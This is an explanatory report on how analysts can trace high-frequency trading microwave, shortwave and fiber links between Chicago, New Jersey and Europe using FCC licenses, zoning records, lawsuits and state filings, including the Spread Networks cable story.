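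The UK comes closest to the American system. Its regulator, Ofcom, has a public register of licenses, including those for individual fixed links. But some licenses are block-assigned, and Ofcom explained in reply to a 2024 request for the addresses of a mobile network company's equipment that the holder of such a license may set up as many links as it likes within the specified frequencies. Unlike a point-to-point license, a block-assigned license doesn't have to identify particular hops. McKay's 28 GHz area license in New Jersey creates the same gap.

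France's frequency agency, ANFR, runs an online map of antenna sites called Cartoradio. Germany's Federal Network Agency also has a map of transmitter sites, but the map is meant to show safety distances for radio emissions and doesn't name the operators. For Belgium, Laumonier had to work from separate files on each site, at least in 2014.

Records organized by site are harder to join into a route than the FCC's, which give both ends of a hop. If a file includes the direction of a dish, an analyst can draw a line from the mast and look along it for the next mast. But an error of 1 degree moves the far end of a 50 km hop by about 900 m. In Liège, where Vigilant and McKay were both within about a kilometer of Jump's tower, an error that size could lead the analyst to pick the wrong firm.

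The map also goes out of date when exchanges move. Jump's branch through Ramsgate led to Basildon because Euronext was there. Euronext's main data center is now in Italy. *Euronext microwave link aims to cut HFT advantage in Europe* reports that the exchange has planned a microwave connection from that data center to London for banks, which struggle to compete with trading firms that already use microwave. Mapping the current routes would mean searching the registers of countries that Laumonier's 2014 map did not need to cover.

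## Shortwave stations near Chicago and their experimental licenses

A chain of microwave towers can't cross the Atlantic, so traders who wanted Chicago prices in London or Frankfurt long depended on undersea fiber. In March 2018, Bob Van Valzah found evidence that some of them were trying shortwave radio instead. He was a radio amateur and a performance engineer for trading firms in Chicago, on leave between jobs. *Shortwave Trading*, a series he wrote for Laumonier's blog, describes how mud on a bike path forced him to detour through an industrial park in West Chicago, where he saw a tower with four huge antennas.

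### A tower with the wrong antennas

Unlike most tall radio towers in the area, this one had no triangular frame of cell phone antennas. It carried the type of antennas that radio amateurs use to talk across oceans, with a microwave dish between the top two. In the garbage at the base, Van Valzah found a box from a maker of software-defined radios, which engineers can reprogram for new kinds of signals.

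According to his 2018 conference slides, also titled *Shortwave Trading*, U.S. Cellular built the tower in 2009, had stopped using it by 2012 and sold it at the end of 2014. The dish pointed to the CME's data center in Aurora, and the big antennas pointed northeast, toward Europe.

He then searched the FCC's database for experimental shortwave stations within 100 miles of the CME and got nine results. Two were errors, four had no shortwave antennas, and one was the tower he already knew about. The other two, in Wanatah, Indiana, and Elburn, Illinois, each had shortwave antennas and a microwave dish.

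| Site | Power (kW) | Antenna heading | Connection to Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Chicago | 36 | Northeast | Dish pointing to the CME |
| Wanatah | 768 | About 45° | Tower owner's microwave link to Oak Forest, Illinois, then another company's network |
| Elburn | 808 | 48° | Dish pointing to the CME, 16 miles away |

The power figures are presumably effective radiated power, which includes the antenna's focusing effect. A 20 kW transmitter has an effective radiated power of 800 kW if its antenna concentrates the signal 40-fold.

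Van Valzah also found no shortwave antenna in Alpine, New Jersey, on June 9, 2018, although the FCC had approved construction there on August 1, 2017. He later reported a fourth site with a link between Chicago and Europe. In The SWLing Post's *Shortwave Trading Part IV (Final Post)* (2018), he says his next employment contract would bar him from publicly discussing trading technology, so he left readers a list of places to watch.

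### Ten milliseconds faster, at the speed of dial-up

Microwaves pass through the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. But the ionosphere bends shortwave signals, at roughly 3 to 30 MHz, back toward the ground. These signals can then bounce up again and cross an ocean in a few skips, with no towers in between.

Van Valzah estimated that a signal takes about 20 ms from the CME to Europe by shortwave and about 30 ms by fiber. These are round figures, since light needs about 21 ms to travel the 6,400 km to London and 23 ms to travel the 7,000 km to Frankfurt. But the 10 ms difference is about right. Radio World's *Mystery Surrounds 3 Pending U.S. Shortwave Stations* cites Deutsche Börse figures that put shortwave 9 ms ahead of undersea cables between Chicago and Frankfurt.

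Shortwave has this lead but much less capacity than microwave. The widest channels in one Chicago-area firm's shortwave license were 48 kHz, while a microwave channel is typically about 30 MHz, some 600 times as wide. The shortwave bands are also noisy, and copies of a signal that take different paths through the ionosphere arrive at slightly different times and interfere with each other. The best frequency changes with the time of day, the season and the 11-year solar cycle, so a station has to keep switching frequencies.

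Van Valzah warned that a 64-byte packet could use up the whole 10 ms lead. That implies a data rate of

$$\frac{64 \times 8\ \text{bits}}{0.010\ \text{s}} = 51{,}200\ \text{bits per second}$$

which is about as fast as a good dial-up modem. Elsewhere in the slides he gives the capacity as only "a few kbps". At 5,000 bits per second, the same packet would take 102 ms and arrive long after the news had come by fiber. A 20-bit message would take 4 ms and still arrive 6 ms ahead. Twenty bits are enough for a code that means "this contract just rose by two ticks", but not for a normal order message.

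### What an experimental license shows

The firms could not apply for an ordinary license because FCC rules allow businesses to use shortwave for only a few narrow purposes, which do not include private data links to foreign exchanges. Experimental licenses come from a different part of the agency, the Office of Engineering and Technology. They are temporary but renewable, and holders may not provide a commercial service or charge fees.

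Like a microwave license, an experimental license lists the licensee, transmitting sites, frequencies, power and type of signal. The application form also includes the maker and model of the transmitter. For Elburn, the FCC's database also gave the antenna heading. But applicants can ask the FCC to withhold commercially sensitive details, and it routinely agrees. ARRL, the national association of US radio amateurs, reported in 2018 that the public version of one application for Virtu's license WH2XVO left out the transmitter equipment.

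Applicants can also withhold the purpose of a station. In March 2018, readers of The SWLing Post's *Skycast Services experimental HF license renewed* (2018) wondered why Skycast Services had permission to transmit in eight bands between 13.87 and 21 MHz. One reader said the frequencies and signal types explained everything. Another replied that the applicant had blacked out its business model and significant details of its mission. Someone suggested a connection with Skycast Solutions, an in-flight entertainment company. Five years later, it emerged that Skycast Services was related to the trading firm DRW.

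The location of the receiver is a bigger gap. An analyst can follow microwave licenses from tower to tower, but a shortwave link has no relay towers to follow. The receiver may be in another country, outside the FCC's authority, and a station that only receives doesn't need to be assigned a frequency. The published details of these licenses include no receiving site in Europe. An analyst who knows the transmitter's location and the direction of its signal must still find the receiver by other means.

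The signal is easy to pick up, but if the sender encrypts it, a listener without the key hears only noise. Van Valzah assumed any sensible firm would encrypt its signal. After reading about West Chicago, ChrisSmolinski wondered in a forum thread titled *Shortwave Trading* whether radio hobbyists had already heard such transmissions and mistaken them for military ones.

### From an antenna to a trading firm

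Van Valzah required a shortwave trading site to have, at minimum, an antenna pointing toward a distant market and a connection to a local one. Linking such a site to a named firm takes several steps, some more reliable than others.

An antenna's direction is strong evidence that a link goes to Europe, but weak evidence that it serves a particular exchange. The antennas are too big to hide, and at Elburn the FCC's record confirmed the direction. But London and Frankfurt are only about 2 degrees apart from Chicago, and much of western Europe lies in nearly the same direction. Van Valzah labeled two of the West Chicago antennas "London" and two "Frankfurt", but nobody could reliably see that difference from the ground, so the labels are probably guesses.

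**The microwave dish is strong evidence at two sites and moderate evidence at the third.** Broadcasters, armed forces and amateurs all have reasons to point shortwave antennas at Europe, but few of them need a link to the CME, so the two antennas together are much more convincing than either alone. At Elburn, Van Valzah found no license for the microwave hop, so he took GPS readings at the tower and at a point under the dish's path, and confirmed that the line through them led to the CME. The connection from Wanatah is less certain because it ran over two other companies' networks, which could have carried the data anywhere.

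**A license name is weak evidence on its own.** ARRL reported that the West Chicago license, WI2XAJ, belonged to Toggle Communications, but the Skycast guess shows how easily such a name can mislead. The name is still useful for connecting a site with the same company's other filings.

Ownership records are strong evidence, if they exist. Van Valzah had information about who owned the sites but withheld it, saying he didn't want to anger potential employers. Bloomberg used public records to link Jump and Virtu's New Line Networks to a site near Maple Park, apparently the one Van Valzah places in neighboring Elburn. ARRL then looked for an experimental license in New Line's name and found none. One probably already existed under another name, since 10Band, a New Line subsidiary, later stated that it had held experimental authority since about 2017.

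Van Valzah was sure that the firms were "trying to trade over shortwave radio", but Van Valzah's published evidence does not prove that they traded live. An analyst could check whether prices in Frankfurt react to Chicago sooner than fiber would allow, as Laughlin and colleagues did for New Jersey, but the published evidence includes no such test.

### The firms identify themselves

Most attributions in this field never get an official answer. These did, because the firms wanted something from the FCC. On April 28, 2023, seven of them asked for regular licenses in the Shortwave Modernization Coalition's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023). To show that they had experience, they listed their experimental licensees:

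| Trading firm | Licensees | Call signs | Operating since about |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMC | Toggle Communications, RCA Telecom | WI2XAJ, WL2XYM, WM2XTS | Not given |
| Jump and Virtu | 10Band | WI2XNX | 2017 |
| DRW | Skycast Services | WI2XER | 2016 |
| Optiver | County Information Services | WH2XWU, WN2XCR | 2016 |
| Tower Research | m-Wave Networks, Rockland Wireless, Alpha Bravo Communications | WL2XEE, WK2XJK, WM2XZU | 2019 |

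(The dates come from the number of years each firm said it had been operating. Jump, Virtu and their joint venture's parent company all joined the petition separately, which makes seven.)

The list confirms that a trading firm, IMC, was behind the West Chicago site. It also supports Bloomberg's finding about the site near Elburn. Experimental Radio News' *High-power shortwave trading*, an issue of a newsletter edited by Bennett Kobb, places 10Band's station WI2XNX in Elburn, with a second site at Humptulips in Washington State. The firm behind the Wanatah site is still unidentified because the petition's list gives no locations. Skycast and County Information Services both started at about the time the Wanatah towers went up, in mid-2016, so the timing doesn't show which of them was responsible.

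Employees of the firms also gave sworn statements with technical details. 10Band's statement includes the model of its radio, the kind of detail missing from Virtu's earlier application. Optiver's affiliate described a 10 kW transmitter that its staff controlled from several hundred miles away, and software that detects changes in one market, encodes them and decides which to send first. It had also built receiving sites with very little background noise, but didn't disclose their locations. Skycast hoped to test a link between North America and Asia.

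The statements confirm that the stations were for market data, but they describe experiments and don't mention profits. Experimental Radio News reports that 10Band later completed a trial in which it sent financial data to outside participants. The FCC let 10Band continue with up to 50 participants but specified that "this operation is not permitted for stock trading". Skywave Networks, a company with patents on shortwave data transmission, has accused coalition members of using experimental licenses for "production purposes", which Kobb takes to mean regular business.

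### The petition and its opponents

The coalition wants the FCC to permit fixed, long-distance data links on the shortwave frequencies already open to some businesses. Stations could use up to 20 kW of transmitter power and channels up to 50 kHz wide, and would have to share frequencies. The coalition argues that the band has almost no business users, since only 61 of the 21,507 active licenses between 2 and 25 MHz were for business use.

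The FCC received about 900 comments on the proposal, many of them objections from radio amateurs. The proposal excludes the bands reserved for amateurs but would allow powerful stations right next to them. Amateurs may use at most 1,500 watts, and many use 100. The NTIA, which manages the federal government's use of spectrum, also raised concerns (NTIA, 2023), and the Coast Guard feared more background noise across the band.

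The technical dispute is about how much a 20 kW signal would disturb others. The coalition's engineer modeled transmitters in Chicago and New York in 1,440 scenarios that varied the frequency, direction, season, time of day and solar activity. He found that stations on the same frequency could sometimes interfere but could avoid this by switching channels. Interference on neighboring frequencies was very unlikely if transmitters suppressed stray signals by 35 decibels, a factor of about 3,000. According to Radio World's *Financial Traders Seek Permanency for Shortwave Data*, ARRL objected that the study ignored signals traveling along the ground and assumed the noise levels of residential areas. A listener in a quiet rural area can hear much weaker signals, so would notice more interference.

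The coalition also points out that its members had operated for years without a verified complaint. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the FCC had exempted some of the stations from transmitting their call signs, which made it hard for listeners to identify the source of a signal. In early 2021, most members received a letter from a law firm alleging interference. The coalition dismissed it because it named no station, but the missing call signs could explain that omission.

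The FCC ended these exemptions in December 2025, after existing users of the spectrum complained. Stations must now give their call signs in plain voice or Morse code at least every 30 minutes, according to This Week in Amateur Radio's *FCC Reminds Experimental HF Stations to Identify Themselves* (2026). This should help outside analysts too, since anyone who hears a call sign can look up the licensee.

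Parts of the license files remain confidential. Skywave asked for the withheld parts of applications from seven licensees in the coalition, arguing that firms can't use experiments to support a rule change and keep the details secret. The FCC's engineering office refused. The full Commission took up Skywave's appeals in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), adopted on December 19. Experimental Radio News' *HF trading lobby presses on* reports that the Commission upheld the refusals.

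Three companies outside the coalition applied instead for shortwave broadcasting licenses. In January 2025 the FCC approved stations in Maple Park and Batavia, near Chicago, and in Alpine, but only for broadcasts that the general public can receive. It rejected the two Illinois applicants' plans to add private or encoded data.

Coalition consultants met FCC staff on December 5, 2025, and complained that "permanent inaction is ultimately a form of denial". The petition was still pending in early 2026, and there is no sign of a decision as of December 2026. Until the FCC decides, the firms must rely on temporary licenses that prohibit commercial service.

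## Land purchases, lawsuits and zoning files around the US links

Besides spectrum, a radio link needs land, towers and building permission, all of which leave records. These records are less systematic than the FCC's database, but they sometimes include details that a license omits, such as the price of a site or why a firm wanted it. Much of this paperwork comes from conflict. Applicants who want to exceed a height limit have to justify the tower's height and location, neighbors who object ask what it is for, and rivals complain to a regulator or sue.

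### A $14 million field in Aurora

The leading firms' dishes stood several hundred meters from the CME's data center because the exchange didn't allow them on its roof. In May 2017, Bloomberg published a photograph of a diesel generator in a field across the road, connected to a short pole with two small antennas. MacKenzie explains that the antennas' slight upward tilt showed they were exchanging signals with a nearby microwave tower. Bloomberg reported that a company affiliated with Jump Trading had paid $14 million for the field.

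The $14 million spent on the land would have built 56 hops at $250,000 each, the top of Laughlin and colleagues' range, or nearly three routes like Jefferson Microwave's. MacKenzie heard that Jump planned to resell most of the land, so the position itself was probably worth less than the full price. Still, the purchase gives some indication of what a firm will pay to be a few hundred meters closer, which license files don't record.

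Radio saves about 1.67 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) per meter compared with fiber. If the antennas replaced 300 m of cable, they saved

$$300 \times 1.67\,\text{ns} \approx 500\,\text{ns} = 0.5\,\mu\text{s}$$

Saving a full microsecond, the most that MacKenzie mentions, would take 600 m. But even half a microsecond is more than the gap between the two leading networks to Secaucus in 2020.

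The data center's owner then put up the tower in its grounds, at least 30 m closer than Jump's antennas or those its rivals had built in response. By the same arithmetic, 30 m is worth about 50 nanoseconds. That matters in this business, where the fastest trading systems took 84 nanoseconds to respond to a signal, according to 2018 figures from the Eurex exchange. MacKenzie thought all three firms would have to move to the tower, which would make the surrounding land much less valuable. He couldn't find out what they would pay for a place on the tower.

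Scientel, the possible fourth competitor, planned a rival tower, and the dispute led to a lawsuit. BloombergQuint described it as a standoff over two high-frequency trading towers. Such a lawsuit can reveal details that aren't in a license, because each side has to explain why the location matters, but it doesn't necessarily reveal who will use the network. MacKenzie suspected that Scientel was building its network for an undisclosed trading firm, but he couldn't confirm this or identify the firm.

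### Six small dishes in Mahwah

The New York Stock Exchange wanted to shorten the last stretch of cable at its data center in Mahwah. On April 3, 2019, the township's zoning board voted 5–0 to let it add six microwave dishes, each 1 foot across. Four were to go on an existing 160-foot pole, at a height of 122 feet, and two on the roof. The board's resolution is easy to find because Virtu Financial, a competitor, attached it to *NYSE Mahwah Roof* (2019), a letter of complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock exchanges.

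The exchange needed a variance, or permission to depart from the zoning rules, partly because the roof dishes would reach 51 feet 8 inches in a zone with a 40-foot limit. Under New Jersey case law, it also had to show that it needed the equipment at that particular location. Its engineer therefore testified that a roof antenna would shorten the fiber to a few feet, and that "the closer you are to the data center, the faster you would be." His testimony is direct evidence that the dishes were for speed.

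The resolution also shows that Anova, the company behind the licensee AQ2AT, got approval for the 160-foot pole in November 2015, and that the exchange's site plan dates from November 2018, almost four months before the first hearing. Someone who followed the board's agenda could have learned of the dishes before they went up. A later site visit might have missed them, because the board found that nobody in the immediate vicinity would be able to see the roof. The resolution doesn't specify where the dishes would point, but dishes this small normally serve short hops, so they were probably meant to reach a nearby tower.

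Virtu objected that the exchange had sought room only for its own connectivity business. Competitors would still have to run cable to poles outside the property. Virtu called this a monopoly and argued that it might break the rules against unfair discrimination in access to exchanges. It cited a precedent at Nasdaq's data center in Carteret, where Quincy Data had objected to exclusive roof access in 2013. According to Virtu, Nasdaq assured the SEC that the building's landlord could approve other companies' equipment, but no other company ever got onto the roof.

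Virtu asked for equal access, with cables of equal length. Failing that, it suggested that both exchanges avoid using their roofs until they could offer it. It also proposed giving every firm the same fixed latency between data centers, which would end the race for speed.

Virtu wasn't neutral. It co-owned New Line Networks, which had the fastest route to Mahwah in the 2020 reconstruction, and a rival on the roof could have ended that lead. Parts of the letter also go beyond the attached documents. Virtu writes that the exchange owns the roof, but the resolution names a property company as the owner of the site. Virtu also says it understands that the exchange plans to reserve the dishes for one provider, but the resolution doesn't require this. The sizes, heights and dates are more reliable because they come from the board.

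### A trading tower that met its neighbors

Some applicants are open about trading. In 2025, McKay Brothers asked for permission to build a 275-foot tower in a residential part of Clay Township, near South Bend, Indiana, where the usual limit is 200 feet. WVPE's *Proposed Clay Township 275-foot tower faces push back from residents* (2025) reported that the tower would speed up trades between Chicago and New York. Neighbors feared for their property values and did not want a strobe light outside their windows, and one complained that hedge funds had compromised his retirement home.

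County council member Amy Drake asked why McKay needed a new tower when a 300-foot one already stood nearby. According to WVPE's *Residents mobilize after Clay Township tower vote is delayed* (2025), the developer replied that the tower would support a network for financial firms and might also host phone companies or emergency services. The developer thus confirmed the financial use but didn't say why a new tower was needed.

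One guess is that the old tower would have put a bend in the route. By the formula for bends, a tower 2 km off the straight line between two neighbors, each 45 km away, adds about 89 m to the path, or 0.3 µs of delay. Another guess is that the old tower had no free space near the top.

McKay withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to Murrell's *Clay Township financial tower proposal withdrawn after resident pushback* (2025). Council members had publicly opposed it by then, 95.3 MNC reported in *Financial trading tower proposal in Clay Township now off table* (2025). As with the Richborough masts in Kent, the public learned the planned location, height and purpose of a tower that was never built.

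If a county refuses a tower, the applicant may sue, which puts the arguments in a court file. In *Charles S. Hayes Inc v. St Joseph County et al*, DeGuilio (2018) ordered the county to permit another company's tower. In neighboring LaPorte County, a company called Network Towers challenged the zoning board's findings, and Judge Riley of the state appeals court reversed them. Neither case has any known connection with trading.

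### An unnamed network in LaPorte County

On January 23, three months after McKay's withdrawal, Iron Mountain Towers applied to build a much taller tower in LaPorte County, about 40 km west of the Clay Township site. *Cover Letter and Statement of Need*, which McGrew (2026) submitted for the company, describes the user only as "a private FCC-licensed communications network" that needs to send signals east and west. The tower would be 440 feet tall, plus a 9-foot lightning rod, in a county that normally allows no more than 199 feet.

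The technical details come from *Review of Petition for Special Exception* (July 14, 2026) by Isotrope, a consultancy that the applicant hired. The network would have two 8-foot dishes at the top of the tower, one facing roughly east and the other roughly west. They would operate at 10.8 GHz with a total power of 1.6 watts and relay signals between Chicago's South Side and South Bend.

The file also holds drawings dating back to April 2024, structural calculations and an August 2025 letter from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finding no hazard to aircraft. In a traffic statement, Phillips (2026), the president of the tower company, predicts four to six visits a year, usually by a pickup truck or similar vehicle. A separate statement by Phillips (2026) concludes that the tower poses no particular fire hazard. Neither statement helps identify the tower's user, though the traffic figure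 suggests that someone watching the site would rarely see an engineer.

Some parts of the file are less reliable than others. The cover letter calls the tower self-supporting, but the drawings show guy wires. The letter also says signals must travel "several miles", although South Bend is about 40 km away and the South Side about 75 km. The statement of need promises "reliable coverage" within a service area, which makes sense for a phone network but not for two dishes that each point at a single distant tower. The author probably reused text from a phone tower application.

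The resemblance may also have a legal motive. Isotrope makes the applicant's argument that federal law obliges the county to approve the tower if the applicant proves that it is needed, is in the best location to meet that need, is no taller than necessary and complies with the FCC's limits on radio emissions. The law that McGrew cites protects "personal wireless services", chiefly phone service, and a private relay may not qualify. The applicant therefore benefits if the project looks like an ordinary phone tower, and the drawings include space for phone antennas. For an outside analyst, the dish specifications are better evidence of the tower's purpose than the narrative.

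The tower-height formula gives a rough check on the claimed need. The western hop crosses the southern end of Lake Michigan, so there are no trees or hills for most of the way. For 75 km at 10.8 GHz, the beam at the midpoint must clear:

- Fresnel height: 8.7 × √(75/10.8) = 22.9 m
- Earth bulge: 75² ÷ (50 × 4/3) = 84.4 m

The two dishes must therefore average at least 107 m above the lake. The ground at the site is about 29 m above the water, so a dish 445 feet (136 m) up the tower would be 165 m above the lake, and the Chicago dish would need to be at least 50 m above it. The nearest existing tower is 197 feet (60 m) tall. If the network used a tower of that height on similar ground, the Chicago dish would have to be at least 125 m above the lake. Isotrope's claim that the existing towers are too low is therefore plausible, unless the network could use a very tall building on the South Side.

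The file shows where the tower would stand, how high the dishes would be, roughly where they would point and which frequency they would use, but not who would use the dishes.

### What suggests trading, and what else it could be

The best clue is the location. An analyst can calculate the latitude $\varphi$ at which a geodesic crosses any given longitude $\lambda$. On a spherical Earth, if the two ends are at latitudes $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ and longitudes $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$,

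$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\tan\varphi_1 \sin(\lambda_2-\lambda) + \tan\varphi_2 \sin(\lambda-\lambda_1)}{\sin(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)}$$

The CME's data center is at about 41.80° N, 88.24° W, and Nasdaq's in Carteret is at about 40.59° N, 74.24° W. At the tower's longitude, 86.71° W, the geodesic between them is at 41.75° N, which is also the tower's latitude, so the tower would stand within about 1 km of the line. The geodesic to Secaucus passes about 3 km to the north, and the one to Mahwah about 6 km.

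This looks impressive, but the South Side and South Bend themselves lie close to these geodesics. A relay between them would probably stand within 10 km or so of all three lines, whatever its purpose. The location makes a trading link more likely without coming close to proving one. The other clues have innocent explanations too:

| Clue | Why it fits trading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
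| Long hops from a costly tower | Fewer hops mean less delay | A utility, railroad or emergency service may want a link that doesn't depend on cables |
| 10.8 GHz | New Line Networks mostly used the same band in 2020 | Many other private networks use it |
| Unnamed user | Trading firms often hide behind other companies | Tower companies may keep tenants' names confidential |
| Structural design with two more pairs of large dishes just below the first | Rival trading networks often share towers | The county requires tall towers to have room for at least four more users |

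The FAA letter does not help here because its 35 frequency entries cover mobile phone bands as well as microwave bands, so they would fit almost anything a tenant might install.

McKay's withdrawal from Clay Township just before the LaPorte application is only weak evidence that the two projects are linked. The FAA had cleared the LaPorte tower two months before McKay withdrew, and the first drawings are more than a year older than that clearance, so the tower was not planned as a replacement after the withdrawal. It could have been intended as the next tower on the same route, or it could belong to a competitor or have nothing to do with trading. No source connects the two projects.

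The LaPorte application also never mentions speed and gives only line of sight as the reason for the height. In Mahwah, the exchange's engineer openly cited latency, and McKay's proposal named financial firms as the users. A secretive trading firm might well cite only line of sight, since that is enough to justify the height, but a power company would do the same. Trading is a serious possibility, but nothing in the file confirms it.

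### The license search that would decide

A search of the FCC's database could probably settle the question:

1. Search by location for all microwave licenses and pending applications within 1 km of the FAA's coordinates, 41°45′01″ N, 86°42′26″ W.
2. Keep those with a frequency near 10.8 GHz and a dish about 136 m above the ground.
3. Note the licensee, then follow the hops from tower to tower in both directions, under any company name.

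The link is almost certainly for trading if the hops lead back to Aurora and on toward New Jersey, and almost certainly not if they end at a power station or a hospital in South Bend. A company name alone would be weaker evidence, though a name such as New Line Networks or Pierce Broadband would be nearly conclusive.

An empty result would prove little, because the user may be waiting for zoning approval before applying for licenses for these hops. The application's two path studies could help locate the sites at the other ends, where the user may already hold licenses. A precise bearing for the western dish would help even more, because its 0.9-degree beam is only about 1.2 km wide at 75 km.

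Neither a matching license nor the zoning board's decision had been found by early December 2026. The board was due to continue its hearing on July 21. If the tower is built, the FAA must receive a notice within five days of it reaching full height. Unlike a new license, that notice would show that the tower exists, but it wouldn't identify the user. The FAA's clearance normally expires on February 27, 2027, unless construction has started or the agency extends it.

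## The Spread Networks cable, built in secrecy without spectrum licenses

In late 2010, the fastest link between Chicago and New Jersey was a buried fiber-optic cable that no license search could have found. Spread Networks, a startup in Ridgeland, Mississippi, built it in the same corridor as the later microwave routes, for the same kind of customer and with the same reason for secrecy. Its history is therefore a fair test of how much information an outside analyst loses when a link uses fiber instead of microwave.

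### A straighter path through Pennsylvania

The idea came from Dan Spivey, a former trader at the Chicago Board Options Exchange. Michael Lewis tells the story in his 2014 book *Flash Boys*. By 2008 Spivey had realized a signal in fiber could in theory get from Chicago to New York and back in about 12 ms, while the telephone companies' routes usually took 16 or 17 ms. One Verizon route took 14.65 ms. Verizon didn't seem to know this route was special, so traders ordered several lines and hoped one of them would use it.

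Spivey went to Washington, DC, and got maps of the existing cables. Most followed railroads from one big city to the next, and they bent repeatedly in the Allegheny Mountains of Pennsylvania. The only straight road through the mountains was the interstate highway, where the law didn't allow fiber, so Spivey drew a new line across the state. James Barksdale, the former chief executive of the internet company Netscape, became the majority owner.

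The finished cable ran from a data center at 350 East Cermak Road in Chicago to Carteret, and a spur later connected it to Equinix NY4 in Secaucus. As Hardy (2010), in *Spread Networks to debut low latency New York to Chicago dark fiber*, reported, it was 825 miles (1,328 km) long, with a quoted latency of about 13.33 ms for the round trip, or 6.65 ms one way. A reader of the trade blog Telecom Ramblings could not see how 13.33 ms was possible, but the company's figures are consistent:

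- one way: 1,328 ÷ 199,861 = 6.64 ms
- round trip: 2 × 6.64 = 13.29 ms, which leaves about 0.04 ms for equipment

The length includes coils of slack. Even so, the straightest cable in the corridor was about 200 km longer than the geodesic, compared with 9 km for Jefferson Microwave's route.

Laughlin and colleagues cite media estimates that the cable cost about $300 million, not including the equipment needed to send light through it. That is about $364,000 per mile, and about 60 times their cost estimate for Jefferson's route. The cable opened in August 2010, according to Equinix's *Spread Networks Introduces the Lowest Latency Fiber Network* (2011).

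### How construction stayed quiet

In the summer of 2009, 205 crews of eight were digging, and advisors and inspectors brought the total to about 2,000 people. Lewis writes that the company told them only what they needed to know. The crews worked apart from each other, knew only roughly where the cable was going in their own area, and weren't told what it was for. If a stranger asked, they were to answer, "Just laying fiber." The crews were to tell the head office if someone asked a lot of questions or dug near the line. One worker said that when people asked whether it was a secret government job, he said yes.

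The cover story, if it was one, reached local officials too. In the book's epilogue, *Riding the Wall Street Trail*, Lewis describes a bicycle ride along Route 45 in central Pennsylvania with members of a women's outdoor club. They had watched crews close one lane of the road and dig a trench that Amish children had to jump over. A local government official had told them the cable was a government project to bring fast internet to nearby colleges. The official may not have handled the permits, but the story suggests that people could know where the trench was without knowing its purpose.

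Some outsiders had to know more, because Spread needed lenders and certified equipment from four manufacturers before the launch. Hardy reports that Spread's requirements influenced the design of one manufacturer's low-latency package. These companies hoped to profit from the cable, so they had little reason to talk about it early.

Despite the secrecy, the blog Telecom Ramblings had heard "steady rumors" of a stealth cable between New York and Chicago, but had attributed them to other fiber projects by Allied Fiber or Intellifiber. It learned the builder's name only when a reader sent a link to Spread's new website, shortly before the planned opening in July 2010. Converge Digest's *Spread Networks Delivers 13.3ms Latency for NYC-Chicago Trading* (2010) reported the launch on June 21, the day before the company was due to make its debut at a financial technology fair.

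So the trade press learned of the cable from the company's own publicity. Telecom Ramblings also mentions an SEC filing about roughly $75 million of debt, but the filing seems to have helped only once the blog had a name to search for.

Spread chose when to announce the cable. It needed customers, and an anonymous commenter on the blog gave the price as about $10 million for five years. At that price, 30 customers would have covered the construction cost. A trading firm that built a cable only for itself would have had no reason to announce it.

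### Why light in glass needs no license

The FCC licenses radio links because their signals can interfere with each other. Light in a glass fiber stays inside it, so thousands of fibers can carry the same wavelengths side by side without disturbing each other or anyone outside the cable. The FCC therefore doesn't need to know a cable's endpoints or capacity to prevent interference.

The FCC does regulate common carriers, companies that offer to carry other people's communications. Section 214 of the Communications Act requires them to have the FCC's authority for their lines, but the FCC has given blanket authority for domestic lines in advance. The *Joint Application* (2017) that the fiber company Zayo Group filed with Spread's majority owner when buying Spread cites this authority as the basis for Spread's interstate service. A carrier that relies on blanket authority doesn't have to describe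 its route to the FCC before digging.

According to the same application, Spread Telecommunications, the subsidiary with authority to sell the service, held no FCC licenses or authorizations except those under Section 214. Two little-known affiliates, Midwest Industrial Communications Services and mmW Backhaul Solutions, held millimeter-wave radio licenses with the call signs WQOX949 and WQOD968. An outsider could look up these radio licenses in the FCC's database, but not the company's 825-mile cable.

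The rules are stricter for lines that leave the country. The FCC's *Contents of applications for international common carriers* (2010) requires a formal application to provide carrier service to a foreign point. Spread filed one in January 2011, five months after the cable opened. Spread Telecommunications' *Application for §214 Authority* (2011) identifies the parent company, Spread Holdings. If Spread had sold only domestic service, it would not have needed to apply.

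### What Spread told the states

State regulators knew part of the plan much earlier. On March 24, 2009, Northeastern ITS asked New Jersey for permission to act as a carrier, and the state approved the request on April 27, about 14 months before the launch. The New Jersey Board of Public Utilities' *In the Matter of the Petition of Northeastern ITS, LLC* (2009) describes Northeastern ITS as a Pennsylvania company with its offices in Mississippi and identifies Spread Networks as its parent. It also names the three principal owners, including Barksdale Communications and Spivey's investment company.

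According to the order, Northeastern planned "an east-to-west fiber route" in New Jersey to complement existing north-south cables. The order does not mention Chicago, traders or latency. The nearest hint of these is a remark, alongside mentions of local telephone lines, DSL and other standard services, that private companies could use the fiber to connect "highly valued data-centric facilities" in the state. The company submitted its financial information under seal.

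This order shows that somebody with money was about to lay fiber across New Jersey, and it names a sister company, Job 8. According to the 2017 application, Northeastern also had state authority in Pennsylvania and Ohio, and Job 8 had it in Illinois. If those states had granted their certificates before the cable's launch, an analyst who searched for both names in every state between New Jersey and Illinois might have guessed that the route went to Chicago. But in 2009 the names would have meant nothing to most people, and an analyst would first have needed a reason to read a routine order about an unknown carrier.

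These state certificates don't describe a route in any case. According to the Ohio Legislature's summary, an Ohio application contains the company's name, a contact person, a description of the service and proof of some registrations. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Application Form for Approval of Authority to Offer, Render, Furnish, or Supply* asks carriers to choose from four broad categories. Northeastern was a "competitive access provider", which doesn't suggest trading. These rules apply to companies that sell service, so a firm that laid a cable purely for its own use might not need a certificate.

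The clearest official description of the network came with the sale to Zayo, more than seven years after the cable opened. The 2017 application describes the fiber network Spread had built between New York City and Chicago, and lists interstate service in Illinois, New Jersey, New York, Ohio and Pennsylvania. It doesn't list Indiana, which the cable had to cross. In response to FCC staff's question about where the two companies competed, Zayo Group's *Supplement* (2017) states that almost all of Spread's customer connections were at the two ends of the route, with a few for other carriers in South Bend, Indiana; Cleveland, Ohio; and Greenville, Pennsylvania.

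The supplement doesn't include customer names or capacity. It states that Spread had no end users along the route, only other carriers. Yet Spread Networks' *Northeastern ITS to Provide 10 Gigabit per Second Service to Franklin, Pa* (2012) had announced a connection for a partnership of local public bodies in western Pennsylvania. Either that service had ended by 2017 or another carrier delivered the last part of it. The filings don't show which, even though Spread had advertised this customer.

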